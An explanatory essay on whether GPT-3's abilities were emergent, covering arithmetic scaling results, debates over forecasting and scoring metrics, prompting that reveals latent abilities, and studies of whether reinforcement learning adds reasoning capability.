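People who called GPT-3's abilities emergent often made three claims at once: that nobody had designed the abilities, that nobody had predicted them, and that they appeared abruptly as the models grew. Any of these claims can be true without the others. Researchers might use a steady trend to predict an ability years ahead even though nobody designed it, and a gradual improvement can surprise everyone if no one was measuring it. Developers have to test for abilities they didn't design because their plans for the model don't mention them, and abilities they didn't predict can upset decisions they made before training. Abrupt appearance is the most worrying, since tests on a slightly smaller model would give no warning.

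### Arithmetic at three sizes

Arithmetic is the best GPT-3 case for examining these claims, because sums have clear answers and the small models could hardly do them. With 50 solved problems in the prompt, the three largest models had these scores on 2,000 test problems of each kind:

| Few-shot accuracy | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 11.9% | 55.5% | 100% |
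| Three-digit addition | 0.9% | 8.4% | 80.4% |

Brown and colleagues note a "significant jump" between the two largest models. The largest did better with no examples than any smaller model did with 50. Sampling error is at most about one percentage point, too small to explain the rises.

GPT-3's few-shot accuracy on two-digit addition rises by about 44 points between the 6.7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, and by about 44 more between the 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter models. The first step is slightly less than a doubling in size and the second is nearly four doublings, so the measured curve is steepest between the two smaller models.

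On three-digit addition, accuracy rose 7.5 points over the first step in model size and 72 points over the second, from 13 to 175 billion parameters. The odds of a correct answer were roughly 1 to 110, then 1 to 11, then 4 to 1, so they rose tenfold over the first step and 45-fold over the second. Per doubling of model size, the odds rose by a factor of about 11 over the first step and about 2.8 over the second, so progress slowed by this measure. With no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, these scores can't show whether accuracy rose smoothly or jumped suddenly at, say, 60 billion.

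### Whether anyone designed it

OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text and gave it no component for arithmetic, yet it got 94.2% of 2,000 three-digit subtraction problems right. Brown and colleagues found only 2 of those problems in the training text, and hardly any of the addition problems were there either.

Researchers can look for an ability without designing it, however. Brown and colleagues write in their introduction that in-context learning might plausibly improve with scale as strongly as the loss does, and they present GPT-3 as a test of that idea. They expected a general improvement and looked for its effects, partly with tests they devised, including arithmetic. They did not choose a procedure for adding numbers or train the model to follow one.

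Some researchers think "emergent" is still the wrong word. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a study by Lu and colleagues, which concluded that such abilities result from in-context learning combined with memory and knowledge of language. That may well be true of many tasks, but nobody built in-context learning into GPT-3 either, so its appearance still needs explaining.

The claim applies less well to today's reasoning models, since developers deliberately train them to solve mathematical problems.

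### Developmental stages

In July 2020, the LessWrong user orthonormal suggested in *Developmental Stages of GPTs*, based on the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3, that such networks pass through something like a child's stages of development as they get larger. They master grammar first, then sensible content, then tone and an author's voice. If a moderate number of such stages covers everything that transformative AI needs (AI with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution), then enlarging the same design would be enough to produce it. orthonormal thought that GPT-6 or GPT-7 might be transformative.

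The analogy fits the claim that nobody designs these abilities, since nobody designs a child's stages either. It does not help much with prediction. Psychologists know which stage comes next because they have watched many children grow up. Orthonormal had only one series of models and no older example to compare it with, so GPT-3's results could show that a stage had arrived but not how many were left.

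### The argument over trend lines

The best-known argument about prediction took place in 2021, when Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, debated in an online chat whether powerful AI would arrive gradually or in a sudden leap. MIRI published the transcript on 22 November (MIRI, 2021). Much of the discussion of GPT-3 came in the comments on the transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

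Matthew Barnett, a commenter, had plotted the progress of language models on Penn Treebank, an old collection of news text. GPT-3 was ahead of the trend by only a year or two of ordinary progress, so Barnett did not find it very shocking. Gwern replied that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity on Penn Treebank. Gwern thought nobody could have used the graph to predict whether few-shot learning would arrive at 100 million, 1 billion or 100 billion parameters, what would come after programming, or how low the loss must go before a model could break into computers. Gwern challenged Barnett to find anyone who had forecast few-shot learning in 2018, and Barnett knew of no one.

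Gwern also suggested why a smooth loss curve might hide jumps. Each of the hundreds or thousands of abilities that affect the loss may follow its own S-shaped curve, and if they rise at different times, their sum can look like a straight line. Yudkowsky agreed, and compared arguments from smooth graphs to a shell game, in which people point to one smooth quantity and then expect the important ones to be smooth too. Someone who had watched AI develop on several other planets could use the loss curve to predict when abilities would appear, but no one has that experience.

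Christiano thought models become more useful fairly smoothly with each doubling in size or year of research. On this view, whether a product seems to come from nowhere depends on when someone builds the first version, and people usually build it somewhat before it would be a very big deal. Yudkowsky said that Codex, OpenAI's programming model, had suddenly appeared at a surprisingly high level. Christiano called it a radically better demonstration than anything earlier, but still not useful, and expected its value to grow steadily.

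Christiano said that GPT-3 was much closer to what he had expected than to Yudkowsky's picture. His method did not depend on perplexity, and he was willing to forecast and bet on benchmarks, revenue or the jobs that AI would do. He said that opponents who thought none of these captured what mattered should propose another measure, because otherwise each side could look back at any event and find support for its own view.

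Barnett added two points in Christiano's favour. People who extrapolate trends had failed to forecast few-shot learning, but Barnett thought this would count against them only if they had forecast something different, and he knew of no such forecast. He also found it a little suspicious that the smooth quantities were easy to measure while the supposedly discontinuous ones were not.

Another commenter, Edouard Harris, pointed out that arithmetic is easy to measure. Harris thought that arithmetic ability might well improve continuously with model size, but that developers enlarge their models in big steps. One step can take a model from the bottom of an S-curve to halfway up, and Harris thought this had happened with GPT-3's arithmetic. This reconciles much of the dispute, because an ability can depend smoothly on size and still surprise the people who train the next model if that model is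 thirteen times as large as the last.

Gwern was right that people could not predict from the loss curve when few-shot learning would appear. But that doesn't show that the ability arrived abruptly. Christiano's approach of measuring the ability itself at many model sizes is a way to find out whether it did.

In the debate's one clear forecast, Christiano gave an AI system an 8% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This result favours Yudkowsky's forecast by a factor of two or more, which is modest evidence from a single event. It is also stronger evidence about the pace of research than about scale, because those systems had extensive training in reasoning.

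### How scoring can create a jump

When a task takes many steps and a single mistake ruins it, small improvements at each step add up to a large change in the result. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, it completes L steps with probability

P(all correct) = p^L

Janus, who ran the sorting experiments mentioned earlier, gave a worked example in a comment on nostalgebraist's 2021 essay. The task is 100 tokens long, and the model fails it if any token is wrong.

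| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 10 |
| 99% | 37% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |

The number of errors falls by a factor of ten from each row to the next, while the chance of success rises from almost zero to more than a third and then to nine in ten. Someone who counted only completed tasks would see an ability appear suddenly between the first row and the second.

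Janus meant this as a reason to expect real jumps. A program that works once in 38,000 attempts is useless, but one that works nine times in ten can run a business process, even if its accuracy per step improved gradually. The same table therefore supports both the claim that the model itself changed gradually and the claim that its usefulness jumped.

nostalgebraist had not considered the argument before, and asked why the quality of ordinary writing then improves so smoothly, since it also takes many steps. One reason is that a slightly odd word does not ruin a passage. Another is that even small models get almost every word acceptably right. The effect appears only when accuracy per step passes through a certain range. nostalgebraist thought this might explain arithmetic, if a network has to carry out a sum in several stages, layer by layer, and can fail at each one.

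To estimate roughly how much of GPT-3's jump exact scoring could explain, suppose that a three-digit sum takes three independent steps, one for each column. The accuracy per step is then the cube root of the score, which gives 21%, 44% and 93% for the three largest models. For two-digit sums, the square roots are 34%, 74% and 100%. These curves are less steep than the originals, especially for three-digit sums, but they still rise quickly. Doubling the model's size, from the first of these models to the second, more than doubled the accuracy per step in both cases. Exact scoring is therefore part of the explanation but probably not all of it, although the true number of steps inside the network is unknown and a larger number would flatten the curves further.

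### Emergent abilities as a research topic

By 2022 there were enough such cases for Wei, Tay and colleagues to catalogue them in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On their graphs, performance stays near chance up to some model size and then rises well above chance. They listed three-digit addition and subtraction as emerging in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters, and the four- and five-digit versions at 175 billion.

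Wei and colleagues' definition concludes that because small models lack an emergent ability, nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from them. That does not quite follow, because small models' scores may be flat while some other measurement of the same models is improving. They found this on six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. The loss on the correct answers fell steadily even among models whose accuracy had not begun to rise. They did not think this settled the matter, since the falling loss did not explain why accuracy rose when it did, or let anyone predict the model size at which it would.

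An ability does not always appear at the same model size. Wei and colleagues note that better training data can lower the size required. They also cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned Google's LaMDA models to write out their working for eight-digit addition. Writing out the working began to help at 40 million parameters, less than 1/4,000 of GPT-3's size.

The best example of failed prediction in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" is WiC, a test of word meanings on which GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Brown and colleagues had reasonably suggested that GPT-3 might have failed because it reads text in one direction only, and that a model reading in both directions might do better. Scale alone turned out to be enough, since Google's PaLM, which also reads in one direction, rose well above chance when Google enlarged it from 62 to 540 billion parameters.

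### The mirage argument

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the sharpness came from the scoring. They assumed that the loss per token falls as a power law, converted that loss into a probability p of getting each token right, and raised p to the power of the answer's length L, as in Janus's example. The resulting curves looked much like the published ones. Counting wrong tokens instead, which gives roughly L(1 − p), produced smooth curves from the same assumptions.

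"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, with two examples in the prompt. When only exact answers counted, accuracy on the longer answers stayed near zero and then rose sharply as model size increased. Scoring the same outputs by how many tokens needed correcting showed gradual improvement.

A model with a true accuracy of 0.01% will usually score zero on a 2,000-question test, so "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also generated more test problems. On the larger tests, every model scored above chance, including the smallest, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer. OpenAI's own figures hint that smaller models had some ability. The 6.7-billion-parameter model's 0.9% on three-digit addition is about 18 correct answers, while random guessing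 among the possible sums would be expected to give one or two.

For models outside the GPT-3 family, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" relied on published results. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier work had identified in BIG-Bench appeared under just two measures, exact match and the choice of the right option from a list. This is weaker evidence than it sounds for blaming the choice of measure, because those two are the standard ways to mark language tasks, and many of the 39 measures compared concern things like gender bias. The paper also reports creating "emergent" abilities in image networks by adopting a stricter measure.

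Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that there was no evidence that the whole was greater than the sum of its parts. That claim is slightly too strong for GPT-3. The researchers had access to only four model sizes, and the largest two had 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold difference. A smooth line through four points can't rule out a sharp rise within that gap. Counting wrong tokens also gives credit for skills other than addition. If the answer is 7,845, a model that writes 7,800 gets half the digits right, but it may only have estimated the size of the sum.

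### Replies to the mirage argument

Du and colleagues replied in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that a measure can improve smoothly because it measures the wrong thing. One popular measure is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. If a model learns only that the answer is always one of four letters, it might raise each letter's probability from 1% to 25%. Its score would rise 25-fold, although it still couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones.

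They made a similar objection to the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to smooth out LaMDA's results. This score is the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. On questions with four options, a model that always puts 100% on the first option averages 1.5, and a model that always puts 25% on each averages 0.75. The second model's score is half the first's, even though neither model's answer depends on the question.

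Du and colleagues found tasks on which performance, even when measured continuously, began to rise only once the training loss had fallen to a certain level. They therefore proposed defining emergence by loss instead of size. This would help with forecasting, since the loss is predictable. But someone has to observe the turning point for each ability first. Forecasters could then predict when a larger model will show that ability, but not which new one will appear next, so Gwern's questions from 2021 would remain unanswered.

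There is also a theoretical case for real thresholds. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. This threshold remains however performance is measured. The result shows that abilities can appear abruptly, but not that GPT-3's arithmetic did. The 13-billion-parameter model had 40 layers, and nothing suggests that adding three-digit numbers needs more layers than that.

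The dispute is now partly about what counts as emergence. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability is still emergent if it jumps under a pass-or-fail measure but improves steadily under a finer one. The finer measure is usually more informative for understanding the network, though pass or fail may be what matters to someone deciding whether to release a model that might write working malware. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the metric argument fully ruled out emergence, and in October 2026 *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness as contested.

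### Forecasting scores from smaller models

If scoring is most of the problem, a better choice of measure should make abilities predictable in advance. OpenAI tried this with GPT-4. Its 2023 technical report describes a forecast of the model's pass rate on part of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. The forecast used the logarithm of the pass rate. This is a natural choice if success requires many correct steps, because

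ln(p^L) = L · ln p

and the logarithm therefore changes gradually even while the pass rate itself shoots up. It only works if the small models sometimes succeed, so that there is a pass rate to measure. The forecast was accurate, but the same report gives a counterexample. On a test called Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, larger models had been doing worse, and GPT-4 reversed the trend.

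Successful forecasts seem to be less common than the HumanEval result suggests. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalysed published data and found that task performance closely followed a simple linear law in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the experimental set-up could alter the trend completely. A trend can also change with the wording of the prompt, which makes it hard to say exactly what is being forecast.

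Chance in training is another obstacle. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many copies of the same model from different random starting points. On some tasks, the copies split into a group that had learned the task and a group that had not. Larger models were more likely to learn the task, and this probability changed gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could still see a sudden jump, at a point that depended partly on chance. OpenAI trained only one GPT-3 model of each size, so a second 13-billion-parameter model might have scored well above or below the first one's 55.5% on two-digit addition.

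### Which of the three claims still stands

Nobody designed GPT-3's ability to do arithmetic, and the dispute over how to measure it doesn't change that. OpenAI hoped that a larger model would learn more skills from text, but it didn't specify arithmetic as one of them.

No one is known to have predicted how large a model would have to be to add three-digit numbers or learn from a few examples. Developers can now forecast some scores quite well, but only if they already know which task to measure and smaller models occasionally succeed at it. These methods cannot forecast abilities that no one has thought to test.

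GPT-3's results do not establish that its ability to do arithmetic appeared abruptly. Much of the apparent jump comes from scoring that gives no credit for partly correct answers and from the lack of models between 13 and 175 billion parameters. The evidence for the rest of the jump comes from only one model of each size. Testing several models at each of 25, 50 and 100 billion parameters would have done much to settle the question.

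## Abilities that a model has but a given prompt does not reveal

Every score in the GPT-3 paper depends on a prompt as well as a model, and another prompt could give a very different score. In Janus's sorting test, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 28% to 76% when the prompt looked like Python documentation. A low score can therefore mean that a model lacks an ability, or that the prompt didn't bring it out. Anyone who claims that models contain unused abilities needs a way to tell these cases apart.

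### Gwern's rule

On 17 July 2020 Gwern reminded GPT-3 users on Twitter: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Sampling means having the model generate text. Gwern wrote that when GPT-3 had seemed to fail, a different prompt and settings nearly always worked eventually. The rule resembles the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

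A model can do a task if it does the task with at least one prompt, so one success is enough to establish the ability. Failure with ten prompts doesn't establish that the model can't do the task, because that is a claim about every possible prompt, and nobody can try them all. A GPT-3 prompt can hold up to 2,048 tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000, so the number of possible prompts has more than 9,600 digits.

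Failure to elicit an ability from a model is evidence, though not proof, that the model lacks it, and the evidence is stronger the harder people have tried. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability, and that a week of skilled prompting would find it 80% of the time if it were there. After a week without success, the probability falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or 17%. A single try with the first prompt that came to mind would hardly lower it.

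A correct answer also does not always show that a model has the ability being tested. The model may have guessed on a yes-or-no question, or the prompt may have contained the answer.

### A definition with a limit

If someone says that GPT-3 has an ability but nobody has found the right prompt yet, no experiment can refute the claim. Its defender can blame the prompt for every failure, and could defend any other ability in the same way. The claim becomes testable once it comes with a limit:

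latent capability = best score over a stated set of prompts and attempts − default score

A claim that a model has an ability a given prompt does not reveal should specify which prompts are allowed, how many attempts the model gets at each question, how long its answers may be, and how to choose between attempts that disagree. It should also specify the default setup used for comparison, because a bad default makes the difference in performance look large.

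The number of attempts matters a great deal. If each attempt is right with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that picks at random among ten possible answers is right 10% of the time with one attempt. Eight attempts include the right answer 57% of the time, and 64 attempts include it 99.9% of the time. If the best score counts a question as solved whenever any of 64 attempts is right, random guessing would count as 90 percentage points of latent capability.

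In this case, however, only a person who already knows the right answer can pick it out of the 64 attempts. Singling out one of ten answers takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information, and picking one of 64 attempts can supply up to 6 bits, so the selection alone can supply the whole answer. Someone who knows that the answer is "no" can do the same thing more slowly by rewording the prompt until the model outputs "no".

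Giving a model many attempts is more legitimate when a program can check an answer without knowing it beforehand, for example by running code against tests or verifying a formal proof. A model that succeeds once in 64 tries is then useful, and its success is also some evidence of ability if blind guesses would almost never pass the check.

### Teaching GPT-3 to recognise nonsense

In the summer of 2020, the programmer Kevin Lacker gave GPT-3 an informal Turing test. It did well on simple factual questions, but it also gave direct answers to absurd ones, such as that the sun has one eye and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. This looked like good evidence that GPT-3 could not distinguish nonsense questions from sensible ones.

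Nick Cammarata, then at OpenAI, replied that the prompt had not specified what kind of AI the model was supposed to imitate. Cammarata added two examples of nonsense questions and an introduction describing a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense. GPT-3 then began to reject nonsense questions.

Arram Sabeti tested this more thoroughly in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, using a prompt with thirteen answered questions, five of them nonsense. Sabeti had GPT-3 choose the most probable token at each step, and scored it on whether it correctly treated each question as sensible or nonsense, even if its answer was wrong.

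| Kind of question | Example | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Common facts | What is the capital of California? | 10 of 10 |
| Rarer or more complicated | What is the best form of government? | 8 of 10 |
| Sensible but physically impossible | Can I jump to the moon? | 6 of 6 |
| Sensible but unknowable | What have I got in my pocket? | 5 of 10 |
| Nonsense | How much does red weigh? | 14 of 15 |

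The one nonsense question that got through asked for the volume of a square, a mistake that people make too.

This clearly illustrates Gwern's rule. The model that answered Lacker's questions had some ability to tell them from sensible ones, but Lacker's prompt did not elicit it. The scores in the table are slightly inflated, however. GPT-3 at first rejected a question about how a computer hard drive works. Sabeti noticed that every example beginning with "How" was nonsense, added two sensible ones, and counted the question as correct once GPT-3 accepted it. The change was reasonable, but it depended on knowing which answer was wrong.

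Sabeti also rewrote some of the nonsense examples as sensible questions, and the table leaves these out. GPT-3 rejected six of the eight, including "How do you spackle a wall?" and "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?" It seems to have relied partly on how closely a question resembled the examples.

Ernest Davis (2022), a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that GPT-3 was really separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. Davis tested this with odd but meaningful questions. The prompt allowed three responses: the answer, "I don't know" for a meaningful question it could not answer, and "yo be real" for nonsense. GPT-3 responded "yo be real" when asked whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, and "I don't know" when asked whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. Davis reported every question tried with this prompt and concluded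 that GPT-3 did better than chance but was not reliable.

Both explanations predict that GPT-3 will reject a question about the weight of red. Their predictions differ for sensible questions that hardly anyone asks, and GPT-3 did badly on those in both tests. So the changed prompt showed that GPT-3 has an ability, but a cruder one than recognising nonsense. A better prompt might fix Davis's cases as well, but to show this, someone would have to name the prompt and try it on new questions.

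### Prompts chosen with extra data

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) pointed out in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* that researchers usually chose prompts using many more labelled examples than the prompts contained. OpenAI, for instance, had tried different phrasings and numbers of examples to raise GPT-3's accuracy on development questions.

Perez and colleagues measured how much this extra data helped. They tested nine models, including four versions of GPT-3, on 41 kinds of fact, such as where a person was born. For each kind, they had about twelve prompts and put five examples in each prompt. They tried to choose the best prompt using only those five examples. In one method, cross-validation, they held back one example, measured how well the model predicted it from the other four, and repeated this for each of the five.

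Prompts chosen in this way scored 5 to 7 percentage points below the best ones, which the researchers identified from held-out answers. They closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. With the largest GPT-3 model, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick. In about one case in twenty, the chosen prompt did roughly 40% worse than average. Raising the number of examples to 40 brought no clear improvement in the models small enough to test that way.

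Perez and colleagues concluded that earlier work had significantly overestimated what models can do from a few examples. That is right for someone who has only five labelled examples, but it is a weaker objection to the claim that models have latent capabilities. If a prompt works on fresh questions, the model can answer those questions with that prompt, even if finding the prompt took much more data.

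The objection is stronger when researchers use the same questions to choose a prompt and to report its score. If twelve prompts all have a true accuracy of 50%, each score on a 100-question test has a standard error of 5 points. The highest of the twelve scores will average about 58% if the errors are independent. The extra 8 points are due to chance and would disappear on a second set of questions. Perez and colleagues advise researchers to report every prompt they considered, count all the examples they used in making choices, and ideally run the final test only once.

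### "Let's think step by step"

The best-known demonstration of a hidden ability added only one sentence to the prompt. In January 2022, Google researchers described chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples in a prompt show the reasoning as well as the answer. A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) left out the examples in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They put "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write out its reasoning. They then gave the model that reasoning, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the first number it produced as the answer.

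Most of their experiments used text-davinci-002, a later relative of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. On MultiArith, a set of school word problems that take several steps, the sentence raised its accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7%. It was not the best possible sentence. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) reports that an automatic search found a longer version, ending "to be sure we have the right answer", which scored 82.0%. The latent capability of this one model on this one test therefore depends on which prompts count:

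| Best prompt allowed | Accuracy | Latent capability |
|---|---|---|
| Eight examples showing only answers | 33.8% | 16.1 points |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 61.0 points |
| The sentence from the automatic search | 82.0% | 64.3 points |
| Eight examples with worked solutions | 93.0% | 75.3 points |

The person writing the prompt is unlikely to have supplied the answers, because the sentence contains nothing about the problem and Kojima and colleagues used the same one on twelve datasets. The choice of sentence also matters. Accuracy was 15.5% with "Abrakadabra!" and 18.8% with "Don't think. Just feel.", but 72.2% with a phrase about splitting the problem into steps, which Reynolds and McDonell had suggested in 2021. When the researchers read 50 of the correct answers, the reasoning was right in 94% of them, so lucky guesses explain little of the gain.

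The sentence helps at least partly by letting the model write out its steps. Comparing the two prompts is a fair way to measure what the weights can do, but writing out the steps takes more computation, so the definition has to state how long answers may be. The sentence did not help on every test, and accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, fell from 68.8% to 64.6%.

The gain was smaller in the original GPT-3. Its accuracy on MultiArith rose from 3.3% to 19.0% with the added sentence, and to 44.3% with eight worked solutions. The sentence raised the 6.7-billion-parameter version's accuracy only from 1.5% to 2.3%. So OpenAI's later training accounts for much of the famous figures. Even so, the 2020 model could score 41 points above its default on these problems, an ability that its published scores had not revealed.

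Some of the reported gains come from a poor baseline prompt. One test asks whether a coin is still heads up after four people have each flipped it or left it alone. Accuracy rose from 12.8% to 91.4%, but 12.8% is far below chance on a yes-or-no question. When Kojima and colleagues changed the closing phrase to "The answer is", baseline accuracy rose to 53.8% without any reasoning. Measured from that baseline, the latent capability is about 38 points, not 79. The zero-shot WiC scores in the GPT-3 paper had the same problem.

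### Flat curves that became steep

Under one prompt a larger model may seem no better than a smaller one, and under another it may be far better. Kojima and colleagues gave three sizes of Google's PaLM the word problems in GSM8K, which are harder than those in MultiArith:

| GSM8K accuracy | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 2.1% | 7.0% | 12.5% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 2.4% | 10.5% | 43.0% |

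The last increase in model size added 5.5 points with the plain prompt and 32.5 with the added sentence. These numbers fit a rule of thumb from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), the Google paper that introduced worked reasoning in prompts. Such prompts help most when the task takes several steps, the model is large and the scaling curve is fairly flat.

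BIG-Bench Hard was a tougher test, consisting of 23 tasks from the BIG-Bench collection on which no reported model had beaten the average human rater (*Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, 2023). Suzgun and colleagues, who selected these tasks in 2022, tried adding written-out reasoning to the examples in the prompt. One task, Web of Lies, gives a chain of statements about who lies and who tells the truth, and asks whether the last person is truthful. PaLM scored about 50% at every size with the standard prompt, no better than guessing, but when the examples included reasoning, accuracy rose from about 45% in the smallest model to nearly 100% in the largest.

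The largest PaLM could already do Web of Lies almost perfectly with a different prompt, but anyone extending the flat line would have predicted that even a larger one would fail. Flat curves like this are therefore weak evidence that a task is beyond a family of models. They also complicate the debate about emergence, because whether an ability seems to appear at a certain size can depend on the prompt as well as on the scoring.

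The worked examples may well have helped teach the procedure, which is to go through the statements one person at a time. But they were not sufficient, because the smallest model was given the same examples and still scored no better than chance. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* also found that worked examples with faulty logic helped about as much on these tasks as sound ones, which is hard to explain if the models were copying a method from the prompt.

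Gains on some of the other tasks are less reliable. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a harder successor, notes that 8 of the original 23 tasks have only two possible answers and that some have shortcuts. For example, in a task about naming shapes from drawing commands, three line commands always mean a triangle. A model could score near 100% by using a shortcut like this, though not by guessing.

### Base models with many attempts

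The same question now comes up about reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning (called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, when a program can check the answers). This training greatly raises scores on a single attempt. It might add new abilities, or it might make the model more likely to produce solutions that it could already have found. In the second case, reinforcement learning is a compute-intensive form of elicitation, and the base model already had a large latent capability.

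Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, giving each many attempts at every problem. They counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts was right, a measure called pass@k. With one attempt, the trained models did better, in one comparison by nearly 30%. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version.

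The training seemed to narrow the range of solutions a model produced. During one run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. On AIME, an American mathematics contest, a base model could also solve nearly all the problems that its trained version solved.

With so many attempts, lucky guesses are a serious concern. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K, and for 5 of 6 in AIME after they excluded an ambiguous case. The AIME sample is tiny. The base models also overtook the trained ones in coding, which is more convincing evidence because a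 program is very unlikely to pass a set of tests by luck.

Other researchers have found the same pattern. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29, and its average success rate on a single attempt was 23.5%. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports that two newer base models, from Qwen and NVIDIA, could solve difficult problems without examples, though successful attempts were sometimes rare.

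A solution that turns up once in a thousand attempts is of little use to someone who cannot recognise it. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows that as k grows, pass@k increasingly reflects only whether the chance of success is above zero. The paper proposes reporting the share of problems that a model solves in at least a given fraction of attempts, such as half. By that standard, reinforcement learning often improves a model even when pass@256 falls.

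### Better sampling without training

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) avoided the problem of choosing among many attempts. They asked whether a base model could match a trained one with a single final answer, without further training or anyone checking the answers.

A language model assigns a probability p to every complete answer it could write. Karan and Du sampled answers in proportion to p^4 instead of p, which favours answers that were already likely. If three answers have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, raising each to the fourth power and rescaling gives 61%, 19% and 19%. There are too many possible answers to list, so the method writes part of an answer, goes back to a random point and rewrites everything after it. It then keeps either the old or the new version, using a rule that favours the one with the higher probability under the base model.

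They compared this with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and with lowering the temperature, a standard setting that favours likely tokens one at a time.

| Accuracy | Plain sampling | Low temperature | Karan and Du's method | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics (MATH500) | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming (HumanEval) | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
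| Phi-3.5-mini, programming (HumanEval) | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

On mathematics, better sampling gave 87% of the improvement that came from reinforcement learning, while generating almost nine times as many tokens per answer. This is some of the best evidence that the model already had most of the ability before reinforcement learning. But a lower temperature alone gave two thirds of the improvement, so plain sampling was a poor default. The programming results also slightly favor the sampling method, because the reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems and left Phi-3.5-mini worse at programming than before.

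### Evidence that training adds abilities

Several studies since then have found problems that a model solves only after reinforcement learning. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) reports that a trained model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 48 questions on which its base model never succeeded, 39 of them outside mathematics. Overall, the problems lost through training still outnumbered those gained. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that such losses hide real progress. In its experiments, the trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When the researchers restricted training to the hardest problems, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks.

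The clearest gap appears in *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), which tested a model that reads images on pictures of mazes. The base model never solved mazes with at least two turns or five steps, even with up to 512 attempts. After training, it solved about 10% of the mazes with two turns.

Gwern's rule is a problem for people who say that training creates abilities, because they have to prove that the base model lacked them. A base model that succeeds 0.2% of the time will fail all of 256 attempts in 60% of cases, and a second set of 256 would then have a 40% chance of finding a solution without any training. A jump from no successes in 512 attempts to a 10% success rate is too large to explain this way. Still, the experiment covers only the prompts that the researchers gave the base model, and another prompt might have done better.

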